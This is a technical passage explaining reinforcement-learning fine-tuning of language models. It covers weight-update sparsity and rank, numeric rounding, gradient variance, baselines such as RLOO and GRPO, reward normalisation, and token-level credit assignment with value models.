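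With AdamW, the calculation has to use the actual step instead of the raw gradient. AdamW's first step moves every weight with a non-zero slope by the learning rate, so the three weights change by 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The log-probability of $y'$ then rises by 0.10 instead of 0.15, and an advantage of 1 would have the same effect as an advantage of 2.

### How many weights change

Several teams have compared the weights of real models before and after training. Nearly all of their evidence comes from RLVR or other training on mathematics and reasoning. The main exceptions come from models trained with DPO (direct preference optimization) and similar methods, which fit the policy to a fixed set of preferred and rejected responses. None of these comparisons covers the full RLHF loop with a learned reward model.

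Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of GRPO with verifiable rewards. In a version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion weights, 81% were unchanged after DPO. Miahi and Belilovsky cite the study as evidence about RLHF with PPO, which is a policy-gradient method like GRPO, but the only PPO model in the study was a mathematics model.

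The changes were spread over almost every layer. The team then repeated two training runs, one with DPO and one with an on-policy method for reasoning, and froze the weights that had not changed the first time. No weight in the new models differed by more than 0.0001 from its counterpart in the first runs, and the reasoning model solved 72.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% before. The frozen weights did not need to change, but the model still used them to produce its answers.

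The changes seem to be small partly because the training data are already probable under the policy. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. The KL penalty and a cap on the size of the gradient made almost no difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with both and 68.8% without them.

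Rounding explains much of the rest. Developers usually run models in BF16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, while the optimiser keeps a more precise 32-bit copy (FP32). Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost when the weight is rounded to BF16. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A typical AdamW step in their experiments was 0.000003, so the weight would need roughly 26 steps in the same direction before its BF16 copy changed. They estimate that rounding alone would hide 95% to 98% of single-step changes, and they observed about 99%.

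Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same updates in several formats while training a Qwen3 model of 30 billion weights with GRPO:

| Number format | Weights that change in one step |
|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer rounding than BF16) | 2.43% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, went further and repeated their training in 32-bit numbers. Performance was identical and the sparsity vanished.

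Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding makes updates look sparser but deny that it is the whole cause. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, but BF16 values lie closer together near zero, and a weight of 0.0001 can pass through about 20 of them within that margin. Using a margin that scales with the weight, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after RLVR. The lowest figures came from two models that had trained for unusually long. Most of the weights in these models had changed, so the claim that reinforcement learning changes only a minority of weights does not hold in general.

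Their stronger argument is that the changes tend to fall on particular weights. Five RLVR runs started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one matrix in the middle of the network, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, against 43% expected by chance. Small weights were more likely to change, while "principal" weights, which are largest in a simplified version of each matrix built from its strongest patterns, were generally less likely to. Rounding can explain why small weights change more often, because a smaller update is enough to change them. It less easily explains why training only the principal half of the weights worked worst, while training a selection of small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, came close to full training.

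The team also rotated some layers so that their weights changed but the model's output did not, and the overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers. The team takes this as causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates. But rotation also changes the size of each weight, and therefore its rounding threshold, so the test does not separate the effect of structure from the effect of rounding. Updates also avoided principal weights in two models that the team classes as RLHF, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO, a related offline method.

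### A few strong directions

An update can change every weight and still have a simple structure. The outer product of two lists of 1,000 numbers fills a matrix with a million entries, but the 2,000 numbers determine all of them. Such a matrix has rank 1. Singular value decomposition writes any update $\Delta W$ as a sum of rank-1 matrices, with the strongest first:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

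The first term adds $\sigma_1(v_1\cdot x)\,u_1$ to the layer's output. This moves the output along the same line, $u_1$, for every text, by an amount that depends on how closely the input $x$ matches $v_1$. A single strong term can therefore change the model's behaviour on many prompts.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only this first term for each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full update and added it to the original model. Across models trained mainly with RLVR on mathematics, the reduced versions averaged 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. They may have recovered a smaller share of the improvement. If training raises accuracy from 40% to 50% and the reduced model reaches 49.5%, it has 99% of the final accuracy but 95% of the gain.

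In one RLVR run, the first term made up only 19% of the update's size, so Ye and colleagues enlarged it about fivefold, noting that it would otherwise be too small to have an effect. This single direction is enough when amplified, but the training itself moved the weights in many directions.

This helps reconcile the result with the 2025 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, which found that updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. Rank counts every direction, however weak. Some of the weak directions may also be rounding noise, which *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports in the published weights of a robot-control model. In another robot model, keeping only the four strongest directions preserved nearly all of the gains from reinforcement learning, and removing them made the model perform worse than the original on five of six benchmarks. The optimiser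 also affects how concentrated the updates are. In the comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, SGD's updates to the 8-billion-weight model needed less than a third as many directions as AdamW's to account for 99% of their energy, the sum of the squared singular values.

The strongest direction also changes fairly predictably during training. Cai and colleagues used the first 40% of a training run to predict the final update. For one algorithm, the predicted model averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 53.4% for the fully trained model. For GRPO, the averages were 49.4% and 51.5%. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes a similar method that fits a straight line to all the steps observed so far. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that the gradients concentrate in fewer directions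 as RLVR proceeds.

Mathematics benchmarks may not show what the weaker directions do. Ye and colleagues reduced five trained models to their first direction and tested them on other tasks. The score of a model with 32 billion weights fell from 53% to 47% on an instruction-following test and from 87% to 82% on a safety test. Most scores for three of the other models also fell. The fifth model, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, improved on three of four tests. The team concludes that the weaker directions preserve general abilities, but amplifying the first direction could have caused some of the decline.

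A single direction also recovers less after preference training. When Cai and colleagues applied their method to a model trained with DPO on comparisons of mathematical reasoning steps, the first direction recovered only 62% of the full model's accuracy, and half of all the directions recovered only 88%.

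## Why the updates are noisy, and how baselines reduce the noise

The RLVR gradients that Mukherjee and colleagues measured changed direction from one step to the next, and one likely reason is chance. Each update estimates the policy gradient from a small sample of responses, and another sample would have given a different update. Gradient variance measures how much these estimates differ. For an estimate $g$ that is right on average, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, define it as the average squared distance from the true gradient:

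$$\mathrm{Var}[g]=\mathbb{E}\big[\|g-\nabla_\theta J\|^2\big]$$

The mean squared error of the gradient estimate is the sum of the variances of the estimated slopes for all the weights. It is inversely proportional to the number of independent samples, so the typical error, which is its square root, halves when a batch contains four times as many independent responses.

### A small difference between large rewards

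Suppose a policy gives response A or response B with probability 0.5 each, and a single logit sets these probabilities. The log-probability of A has a slope of 0.5 with respect to this logit, and that of B has a slope of −0.5. A earns a reward of 11 and B a reward of 10. The slope of the expected reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × (11 − 10) = 0.25, so the logit should rise a little.

Without a baseline, the estimate from a single response is 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 if the policy draws A and 10 × −0.5 = −5.0 if it draws B. The average is the correct 0.25, but the standard deviation is 5.25, or 21 times the signal. Each update strongly raises the probability of whichever response was drawn, and only the small difference in size between the two updates reflects that A is better. Averaging 21² = 441 responses reduces the standard error to the size of the signal, and even then the estimate has the wrong sign about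 one time in six.

Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both rewards makes the estimate 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25 for B, so a single response gives the exact answer. An imperfect baseline can also reduce the noise. The standard deviation is half the distance between the baseline $b$ and 10.5, so a baseline of 10 cuts it from 5.25 without a baseline to 0.25.

Gradient variance is easy to confuse with reward variance, which measures how widely the rewards for one prompt are spread. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two in a footnote. In the example, the baseline reduces the gradient variance from 27.6 to 0 but leaves the reward variance at 0.25. Gradient variance hides the signal, whereas the policy needs reward variance, because it can only learn from differences between the rewards for responses to the same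 prompt.

### Sources of the noise

The most basic source of noise is the small number of responses per prompt. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, and Zeng and colleagues note that even large companies often draw 16 or fewer per prompt and rarely more than 32.

Each response also depends on many random token choices. One early token can lead to a wrong solution, so two attempts at the same problem may earn rewards of 1 and 0. Lambert points out that the variance is higher when most rewards are 0 or 1 than when they cluster together.

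The choice of prompts also adds noise. In many runs, a batch contains at most a few hundred prompts, some easy and some hard, and each would change the weights differently. A baseline can remove differences in the level of reward between prompts, but the update still depends on which prompts are in the batch.

In RLHF, the reward model also adds errors. It normally gives the same text the same reward, but its errors vary from text to text, so two equally good responses can receive different rewards. A larger sample averages out some of this scatter, but neither a larger sample nor a baseline corrects systematic errors, such as overrating long answers. As the sample grows, the estimate converges on the gradient of the reward model's rewards instead of people's preferences.

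### Why a baseline leaves the average unchanged

Subtracting a baseline $b(x)$ from the reward subtracts $b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ from each estimate. The average of this term is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b(x)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The extra term from the KL penalty disappeared for the same reason.

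The proof moves $b$ outside the sum, which requires $b$ to be the same whichever response the policy draws. More generally, the baseline must be independent of the response whose reward it is subtracted from. It may depend on the prompt, on rewards from earlier batches, or on other responses to the same prompt, which the policy draws separately. A baseline that depends on the response itself can make the average update wrong. If the baseline in the example were 11 for A and 9 for B, the estimates would be 0 and −0.5, and the average update of −0.25 would favour the worse response.

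### The best baseline is not quite the expected reward

Many baselines satisfy this condition, and some reduce the noise more than others. Write $s$ for the log-probability gradient of a response. Since the average estimate does not depend on $b$, minimising the variance means minimising $\mathbb{E}[(r-b)^2\|s\|^2]$. Setting its slope with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$b^*(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\,r\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}$$

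*The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derives this formula for language models, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) traces it to 2004 work on reinforcement learning. The formula averages the rewards, giving more weight to responses with large log-probability gradients, because an error in the baseline matters most when it multiplies a large gradient.

The formula's baseline differs from the expected reward when the policy favours one response. Suppose A has a probability of 0.9 and the rewards are still 11 and 10. The expected reward is 10.9, close to A's reward. But A's log-probability has a slope of only 0.1, while B's has a slope of −0.9, so the formula gives a baseline of 10.1, close to B's reward.

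| Baseline | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | −9.00 | 0.09 | 3.03 |
| Expected reward, 10.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Variance-minimising, 10.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

The expected reward already removes more than 99% of the variance here, and it takes much less computation than the best baseline, which requires the size of a separate gradient for every response. Zeng and colleagues therefore use the expected reward and call it a heuristic. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, call it optimal, which is exactly true only if the squared size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward. They also mention a compromise called OPO, which weights each reward by the length of the response. Longer responses add up more token gradients, so length is a rough proxy for the gradient's size.

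The expected reward is itself unknown, so developers have to estimate it. If $\mu$ is the true expected reward, the average squared advantage splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}[r]+(b-\mu)^2$$

The baseline cannot change the reward variance, but the second part is the baseline's squared error, which a better baseline can reduce. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) proves that this error sets an upper bound on the gradient variance. The methods below reduce the error in different ways, using a reasonable amount of computation.

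### Baselines in use

A **moving average** of past rewards can serve as the baseline with no extra responses and almost no computation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) describes it as the simple choice for REINFORCE, with the KL penalty already included in the rewards. But every prompt gets the same baseline, which is a particular problem in RLHF because comparisons do not fix the level of the reward for each prompt. Suppose the responses to one prompt earn 17 and 12 and those to another earn −4 and −8. With a common baseline of 4.25, the advantages are 12.75 and 7.75 for the first prompt and −8.25 and −12.25 for the second. The update pushes up the worse response to the first prompt and pushes down the better response to the second. These pushes cancel out over many samples, but they add a lot of noise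 to each batch.

**Greedy response.** In *ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the policy answers each prompt twice, once by random sampling and once by always taking the most probable token (the greedy response). The advantage is the sampled response's reward minus the greedy response's reward. The greedy response depends only on the prompt and the weights, so the average update stays correct. The method requires one more response and one more call to the reward model, but it doesn't need the value model that PPO trains as its baseline. Li and colleagues report that this saves about 46% of GPU memory for a model with 7 billion weights. However, the greedy reward can be far from the average. If rewards are 0 or 1, the baseline must also be 0 or 1, even for a prompt that the policy answers correctly 60% of the time, where the average reward is 0.6. Either the correct answers or the wrong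 ones then have zero advantage and contribute nothing to the update.

**Leave-one-out.** If the policy writes $K$ responses to the same prompt, each one can serve as a yardstick for the others. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other $K-1$ responses:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

Two responses are enough for RLOO to reduce the noise in the first example, where A and B are equally likely. If the policy draws A twice or B twice, both advantages are 0 and so is the update. If it draws one of each, the advantages are 1 and −1 and the estimate is 0.5. The estimate still averages 0.25, and its standard deviation is 0.25, compared with 3.71 for two responses without a baseline. RLOO doesn't require anyone to know in advance that 10.5 is the right baseline. It also uses every response in the update, rather than generating some only to provide a baseline.

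**Group mean.** GRPO first subtracts the average of all $K$ rewards, including the reward of the response being judged. This breaks the independence condition, but it is harmless because the result is always the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. With four responses, the average update points in the same direction but is three quarters of its proper size, which a higher learning rate corrects.

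**Shrinkage.** The average of three other rewards is a rough guide to what a prompt usually earns. Zeng and colleagues improve on it by borrowing from the rest of the batch. Their baseline is a weighted average of the leave-one-out mean for the prompt, $\hat\mu_{\text{prompt}}$, and the mean for all the other prompts, $\hat\mu_{\text{batch}}$:

$$b=(1-\lambda)\,\hat\mu_{\text{prompt}}+\lambda\,\hat\mu_{\text{batch}},\qquad\lambda=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}$$

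Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $v$ is the sampling variance of the prompt mean, and $s$ is the variance of the true means across prompts. The idea comes from Stein's result in statistics that, when estimating several averages at once, pulling each towards a common value can lower the total error. Suppose a batch has 64 prompts with four responses each, rewards are 0 or 1, and success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.37. If the other three responses to a prompt all failed, the baseline is 0.18 instead of 0. With 16 responses per prompt, $\lambda$ drops to 0.10 because the prompt mean is more reliable.

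**Single-stream tracking.** Xu and Ding sample only one response per prompt and compute the baseline from the policy's earlier results on that prompt. For each prompt, a tracker stores counts of successes and failures, and the baseline is the fraction of successes. Before adding a new result, the tracker multiplies both counts by a factor between 0.875 and 0.96, which is lower if the policy has changed more since it last saw the prompt. For example, with counts of 4 and 4, the baseline is 0.5, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.5. With a factor of 0.875, the counts then become 4.5 and 3.5, and the next baseline is 0.56. The advantage always uses the baseline from before the update, so the baseline doesn't depend on the new response. To start the tracker, they sample eight responses to every prompt.

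Zeng and colleagues estimated gradient variance during training by splitting each batch into smaller parts and comparing their gradients. Shrinkage had lower variance than RLOO in four sets of runs, by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1%. The largest reduction is hard to attribute to the baseline alone. Using the leave-one-out mean instead of a perfect baseline raises the average squared advantage by a fraction $1/(K-1)$. If gradient size is unrelated to reward, even a perfect baseline could therefore lower the variance by only $1/K$, or 25% with four responses and 50% with two. Part of the difference may arise because the two runs had already produced different policies when the variance was measured. The team also tested shrinkage in RLHF, using an 8-billion-weight reward model. The model trained with shrinkage had a win rate of 56.7% on one benchmark of general requests, compared with 55.3%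 for RLOO, and 23.4% on creative writing, compared with 20.2%.

Xu and Ding measured the variance of the advantages, without including the log-probability gradients. This variance was nearly 50% lower with their tracker than with raw rewards. They also report that GRPO's advantages varied more than raw rewards, but that comparison includes only groups in which the rewards differed, and such groups naturally have a wider spread.

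### When the average update itself vanishes

A baseline reduces the noise around the average update, but the average itself can be close to zero. In the first example, the true slope is 0.25 times the difference between the rewards, so with rewards of 10.01 and 10 it is only 0.0025. The slope is also small if a much better response exists but the policy rarely produces it. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, and all the others have a reward of 0. The slope for its logit is about 0.001, although the policy could raise its average reward from 0.001 to almost 1.

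In both cases, nearly all the responses that the policy actually writes earn about the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that this is enough to make the gradient vanish. For rewards between −1 and 1, they show that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}[r]^{2/3}$$

where $V(x)$ is the expected reward for the prompt, $L$ is the length of the response, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits react to the weights, and SD is the standard deviation of the rewards. The proof about baselines offers a way to see why. Subtracting $V(x)$ from every reward leaves the gradient unchanged, and what remains of each reward is its distance from the average. If these distances are small, so is the gradient. This holds even if the software could compute the gradient exactly.

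To test this, the team built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that it could compute exact gradients. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on inputs whose outputs at first earned nearly equal rewards, whereas supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward. The team used Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW was developed. Adam didn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which the affected inputs still contribute almost nothing.

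The 2023 experiments also covered seven text-generation datasets, three of which had many such prompts. On one of these, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus did not help. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.54, because the fine-tuning made some good answers likely enough for the policy to sample them. With only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual fine-tuning steps, the final reward was still 96% as high.

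A reward model can create the same problem by giving similar rewards to responses of different quality. Razin and colleagues (2025) used RLOO to train a model of 2.8 billion weights against several reward models, after putting their rewards on a common scale. One reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave them similar rewards, with a variance of 0.11. The others ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, but their variances were between 0.31 and 0.63. True reward, measured by a separate, stronger reward model in place of human judgment, rose more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the others.

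Across the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in training reward after one pass through the data. Its correlation with the increase in true reward was lower, at 0.83, because a policy that quickly learns from a wrong reward doesn't always get better. With longer training, true reward under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A reward model therefore has to be accurate and also give clearly different rewards to the responses that the current policy writes. How much those rewards differ depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

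Even when responses to a prompt can earn different rewards, all the responses in a small group may earn the same one. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that eight attempts will all fail, which makes every advantage in the group zero. Xu and Ding found that the share of GRPO's responses in groups with equal rewards rose from about 60% to over 80% during an RLVR run. A variant called DAPO avoids such groups by sampling responses to each prompt until it has both a success and a failure. By Xu and Ding's calculation, this takes about 10 attempts on average at a success rate of 10%.

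Leaving out groups with equal rewards distorts the advantages of the responses that remain. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that correct answers to very easy prompts then get too large an advantage. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a correct answer has a true advantage of 0.1, but its average advantage in mixed groups of eight is 0.17. Leaving out the equal-reward groups changes the prompt's weight relative to others, but not the direction of its average update, because those groups would have contributed zero.

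### GRPO divides by the spread

RLOO leaves the size of the reward differences alone. GRPO, after subtracting the group mean $\bar r$, also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of the rewards in the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The table compares the two methods on a group of four clearly different rewards and on a group of four almost equal ones, ignoring $\delta$.

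| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | −2.67, −1.33, 0, 4 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 3.01, 3.02, 3.03, 3.06 | −0.027, −0.013, 0, 0.040 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |

If the reward differences between responses shrink by a factor of 100, RLOO's advantages shrink by the same factor, while GRPO's don't change. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5 between the best and worst response means that people would choose the better one 99% of the time, and a gap of 0.05 means that they would choose it 51% of the time. GRPO gives both cases the same advantages, so if the small differences are errors of the reward model, the errors produce a full-size update.

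*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) makes the same point about language models that recommend products or other items, where the reward depends on what a limited number of people chose. If the reward differences within a group are no larger than the sampling error, the sign of GRPO's advantages depends on which people happened to respond. The paper also considers a group of eight responses in which seven have equal rewards and one has a reward higher by the smallest possible amount. The response with the higher reward gets the same advantage as a single complete success among seven failures.

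The division can change which responses the policy learns to prefer. With two responses per prompt, GRPO's advantages are 1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, so only the order of the rewards matters. Suppose responses A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and rewards of 10, 1 and 0. The expected reward is 3.3, so B is below average and RLOO tends to make it less likely. But B is paired with the lower-reward C more often than with the higher-reward A, so GRPO makes it more likely.

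With rewards of 0 and 1, this reversal cannot happen, and the division only changes how much each prompt counts. *What Broke & Why* warns that the division puts the most emphasis on prompts where nearly all attempts get the same reward. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success in an evenly split group. But the seven failures get only −0.38 each, and the evenly split group still has the larger total push, both toward successes and away from failures.

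*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's update for a group equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma_r$, times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the wrong answers. Without dividing by $\sigma_r$, the factor is $\sigma_r^2$. If the gradient differences are the same size, an evenly split group of eight therefore produces an update 1.5 times as large as a 7–1 group does under GRPO, and 2.3 times as large without the division.

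*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls the reweighting a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which drops the division by the standard deviation and another by response length. For the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6, the advantages become −2, −1, 0 and 3. These are RLOO's advantages multiplied by 3/4, so on freshly written responses the two methods differ only by a constant factor, which can be offset by adjusting the learning rate.

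### The case for dividing

Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges weak but genuine signals as well as noise. Lambert notes that dropping the division gives less weight to problems with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones the policy can learn the most from. Dividing by the true standard deviation multiplies the average update by about 10 for a problem with a 1% success rate, but only by 2 for a problem with a 50% success rate. The division partly counteracts the vanishing gradient, provided that at least one response in the group succeeds.

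Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a more formal defence of dividing by the standard deviation. They relate a prompt's reward variance to the local curvature of the objective, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Where the curvature is low, a larger step is safe, and dividing by the standard deviation produces one. They prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO converges faster than unnormalised REINFORCE. Their theory predicts a gain only when prompts differ enough from one another, and their tests on models with 7 billion weights found no statistically significant difference between the normalisation schemes.

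Xiao, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *BNPO*, argue that the division can lower gradient variance when rewards vary widely. They propose a divisor that adapts to the distribution of success rates across prompts, and their formula matches GRPO's when these rates are spread broadly and evenly around 50%. But changing the divisor also changes the average update, so lower variance doesn't mean a more precise estimate of the same gradient. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.1% with both REINFORCE and GRPO, and 48.0% with the new divisor.

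Other RLVR results also show little difference between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of 1 billion weights on school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO, and the gap between the two Dr. GRPO runs was about as large as their lead over standard GRPO. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that with rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of eight, the standard deviations of any two mixed groups differ by a factor of at most 1.51. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore can't distort the updates much, which fits these results.

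Learned rewards have no such limit, because the differences within a group can be arbitrarily small. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 the same advantages as a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared this division with multiplying by a constant of 6, in both cases after subtracting the group mean, on open-ended tasks with finely graded rewards. Multiplying by the constant led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward.

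One can also subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which adjusts the overall scale of the rewards without erasing the differences between prompts. If the two groups in the table made up one batch, the common divisor would be 1.32. The clearly different responses would have advantages of −1.51, −0.76, 0 and 2.27, and the nearly equal ones would all have advantages between −0.02 and 0.03.

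## Dividing one reward among many tokens

RLOO, GRPO and the other methods described so far give every token in a response the same advantage. If a policy makes an arithmetic mistake early in a solution, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update makes the mistake more probable, along with the correction and the filler words between them. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to a reward.

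*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents, which are language models that act over many turns. In a simulated science laboratory, one attempt fails to collect the items for an experiment, while another collects them but misreads the results. Both attempts earn a reward of 0.4, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. If that advantage is negative, the update makes the second attempt's correct collecting less likely because of the later misreading.

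### Right on average, noisy in each response

Averaged over many responses, the basic update makes the slip less likely. Say the policy makes the slip half the time, and reaches the right answer in 30% of the responses with the slip and 80% of those without it. The average reward is then 0.55. A response that recovers from the slip has an advantage of 0.45, and one that doesn't has an advantage of −0.55, so the average advantage of the slip is 0.3 × 0.45 − 0.7 × 0.55 = −0.25. But when a response recovers from the slip, as 30% do, the update makes the slip more likely.

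Irrelevant tokens also add noise. Suppose a response opens with "Well" or "So" with equal probability, which has no effect on the answer, and a later choice between two equally likely tokens determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. Each choice has one logit, and the baseline is 0.5. The later token's logit always moves by 0.25 in the right direction, while the opening word's logit moves by 0.25 up or down at random. With 99 irrelevant choices like this one, the noise has a typical size of √99 × 0.25 ≈ 2.5, ten times the signal. Averaging over about 100 responses reduces the noise to the signal's size.

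Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) warn in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the length of an episode, because each action's effect is mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. Many steps also seem irrelevant to the outcome. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated the probability of success before and after each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems, and most steps changed it little or not at all.

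### One action or many

There are two ways to describe a response in reinforcement learning. In the one-action framing, also called the bandit framing, the whole response is a single action with a single reward. In the many-action framing, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The last token receives the reward for the whole response, and every other token receives a reward of 0.

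With no intermediate rewards, the two framings give the same gradient. In the one-action framing, the reward $R$ multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens. In the many-action framing, each token's gradient is multiplied by the total reward from that token onwards, $G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\dots+r_T$. All of these rewards are 0 except the last, so $G_t=R$ for every token and the estimates are identical:

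$$R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The many-action framing is useful because it allows a different baseline at each token. A baseline $b(x,y_{<t})$ may depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, but not on the token $y_t$ itself. Once the earlier tokens are fixed, the earlier proof about baselines applies to the draw of the next token, so

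$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(R-b(x,y_{<t})\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]=\nabla_\theta J$$

*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that a response's total reward is enough to estimate the policy gradient without bias, even if each token has its own true reward and the trainer sees only the total.

The framings do differ when tokens receive rewards before the end of the response, as they do with a KL penalty. Lambert notes that RLOO subtracts the total penalty for the response from its reward, whereas PPO applies each token's penalty to that token. Under PPO, a token's weight excludes penalties from earlier in the response, which the token can't have affected. This reduces the noise in the update, again without changing its average.

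Many reinforcement learning tasks also discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Lambert explains that $\gamma$ is almost always 1 in RLHF, because the reward is for the whole response and there is no good reason to give its early tokens less credit. With $\gamma=0.99$, a token 500 places before the end would receive less than 1% of the final reward. Discounting may matter again for agents that take separate actions, such as running code.

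### The value model

A natural baseline for a token is the expected final reward given the text so far, written $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt and the tokens before $y_t$. PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict it. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, developers usually start from a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model or the reward model, with a last layer that gives a number at each token. Training minimises the squared difference between these predictions and the reward that the response eventually earned:

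$$\mathcal{L}_V=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tfrac12\big(\hat V(s_t)-G_t\big)^2$$

If six of the policy's ten continuations of an opening earned a reward of 1 and the other four earned 0, the value model would have the lowest loss if it predicted 0.6. In practice, the policy rarely writes the same opening twice, so the value model has to generalise from similar texts. The expected reward it has to predict also changes as the policy learns. The value model for a policy with 7 billion weights takes 112 GB of memory, including its optimiser.

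If value predictions are exact and there are no intermediate rewards, a token's advantage is the change in expected reward that it causes, $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. For the last token, the final reward $R$ replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. Over a whole response, these changes add up to $R-V(s_1)$ because the intermediate values cancel. *OPPO* (2026) calls this total the "credit budget". For example, if a response starts with an expected reward of 0.5 and ends with a reward of 1, its tokens' advantages add up to 0.5, and most of them may be zero.

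### Generalized advantage estimation

Real predictions contain errors, so a trainer has to choose how far to rely on them. Schulman and colleagues, who were training simulated robots to walk, proposed generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which sets this with a single number, $\lambda$. First, GAE computes a one-step error for each token, the difference between one prediction and the next:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

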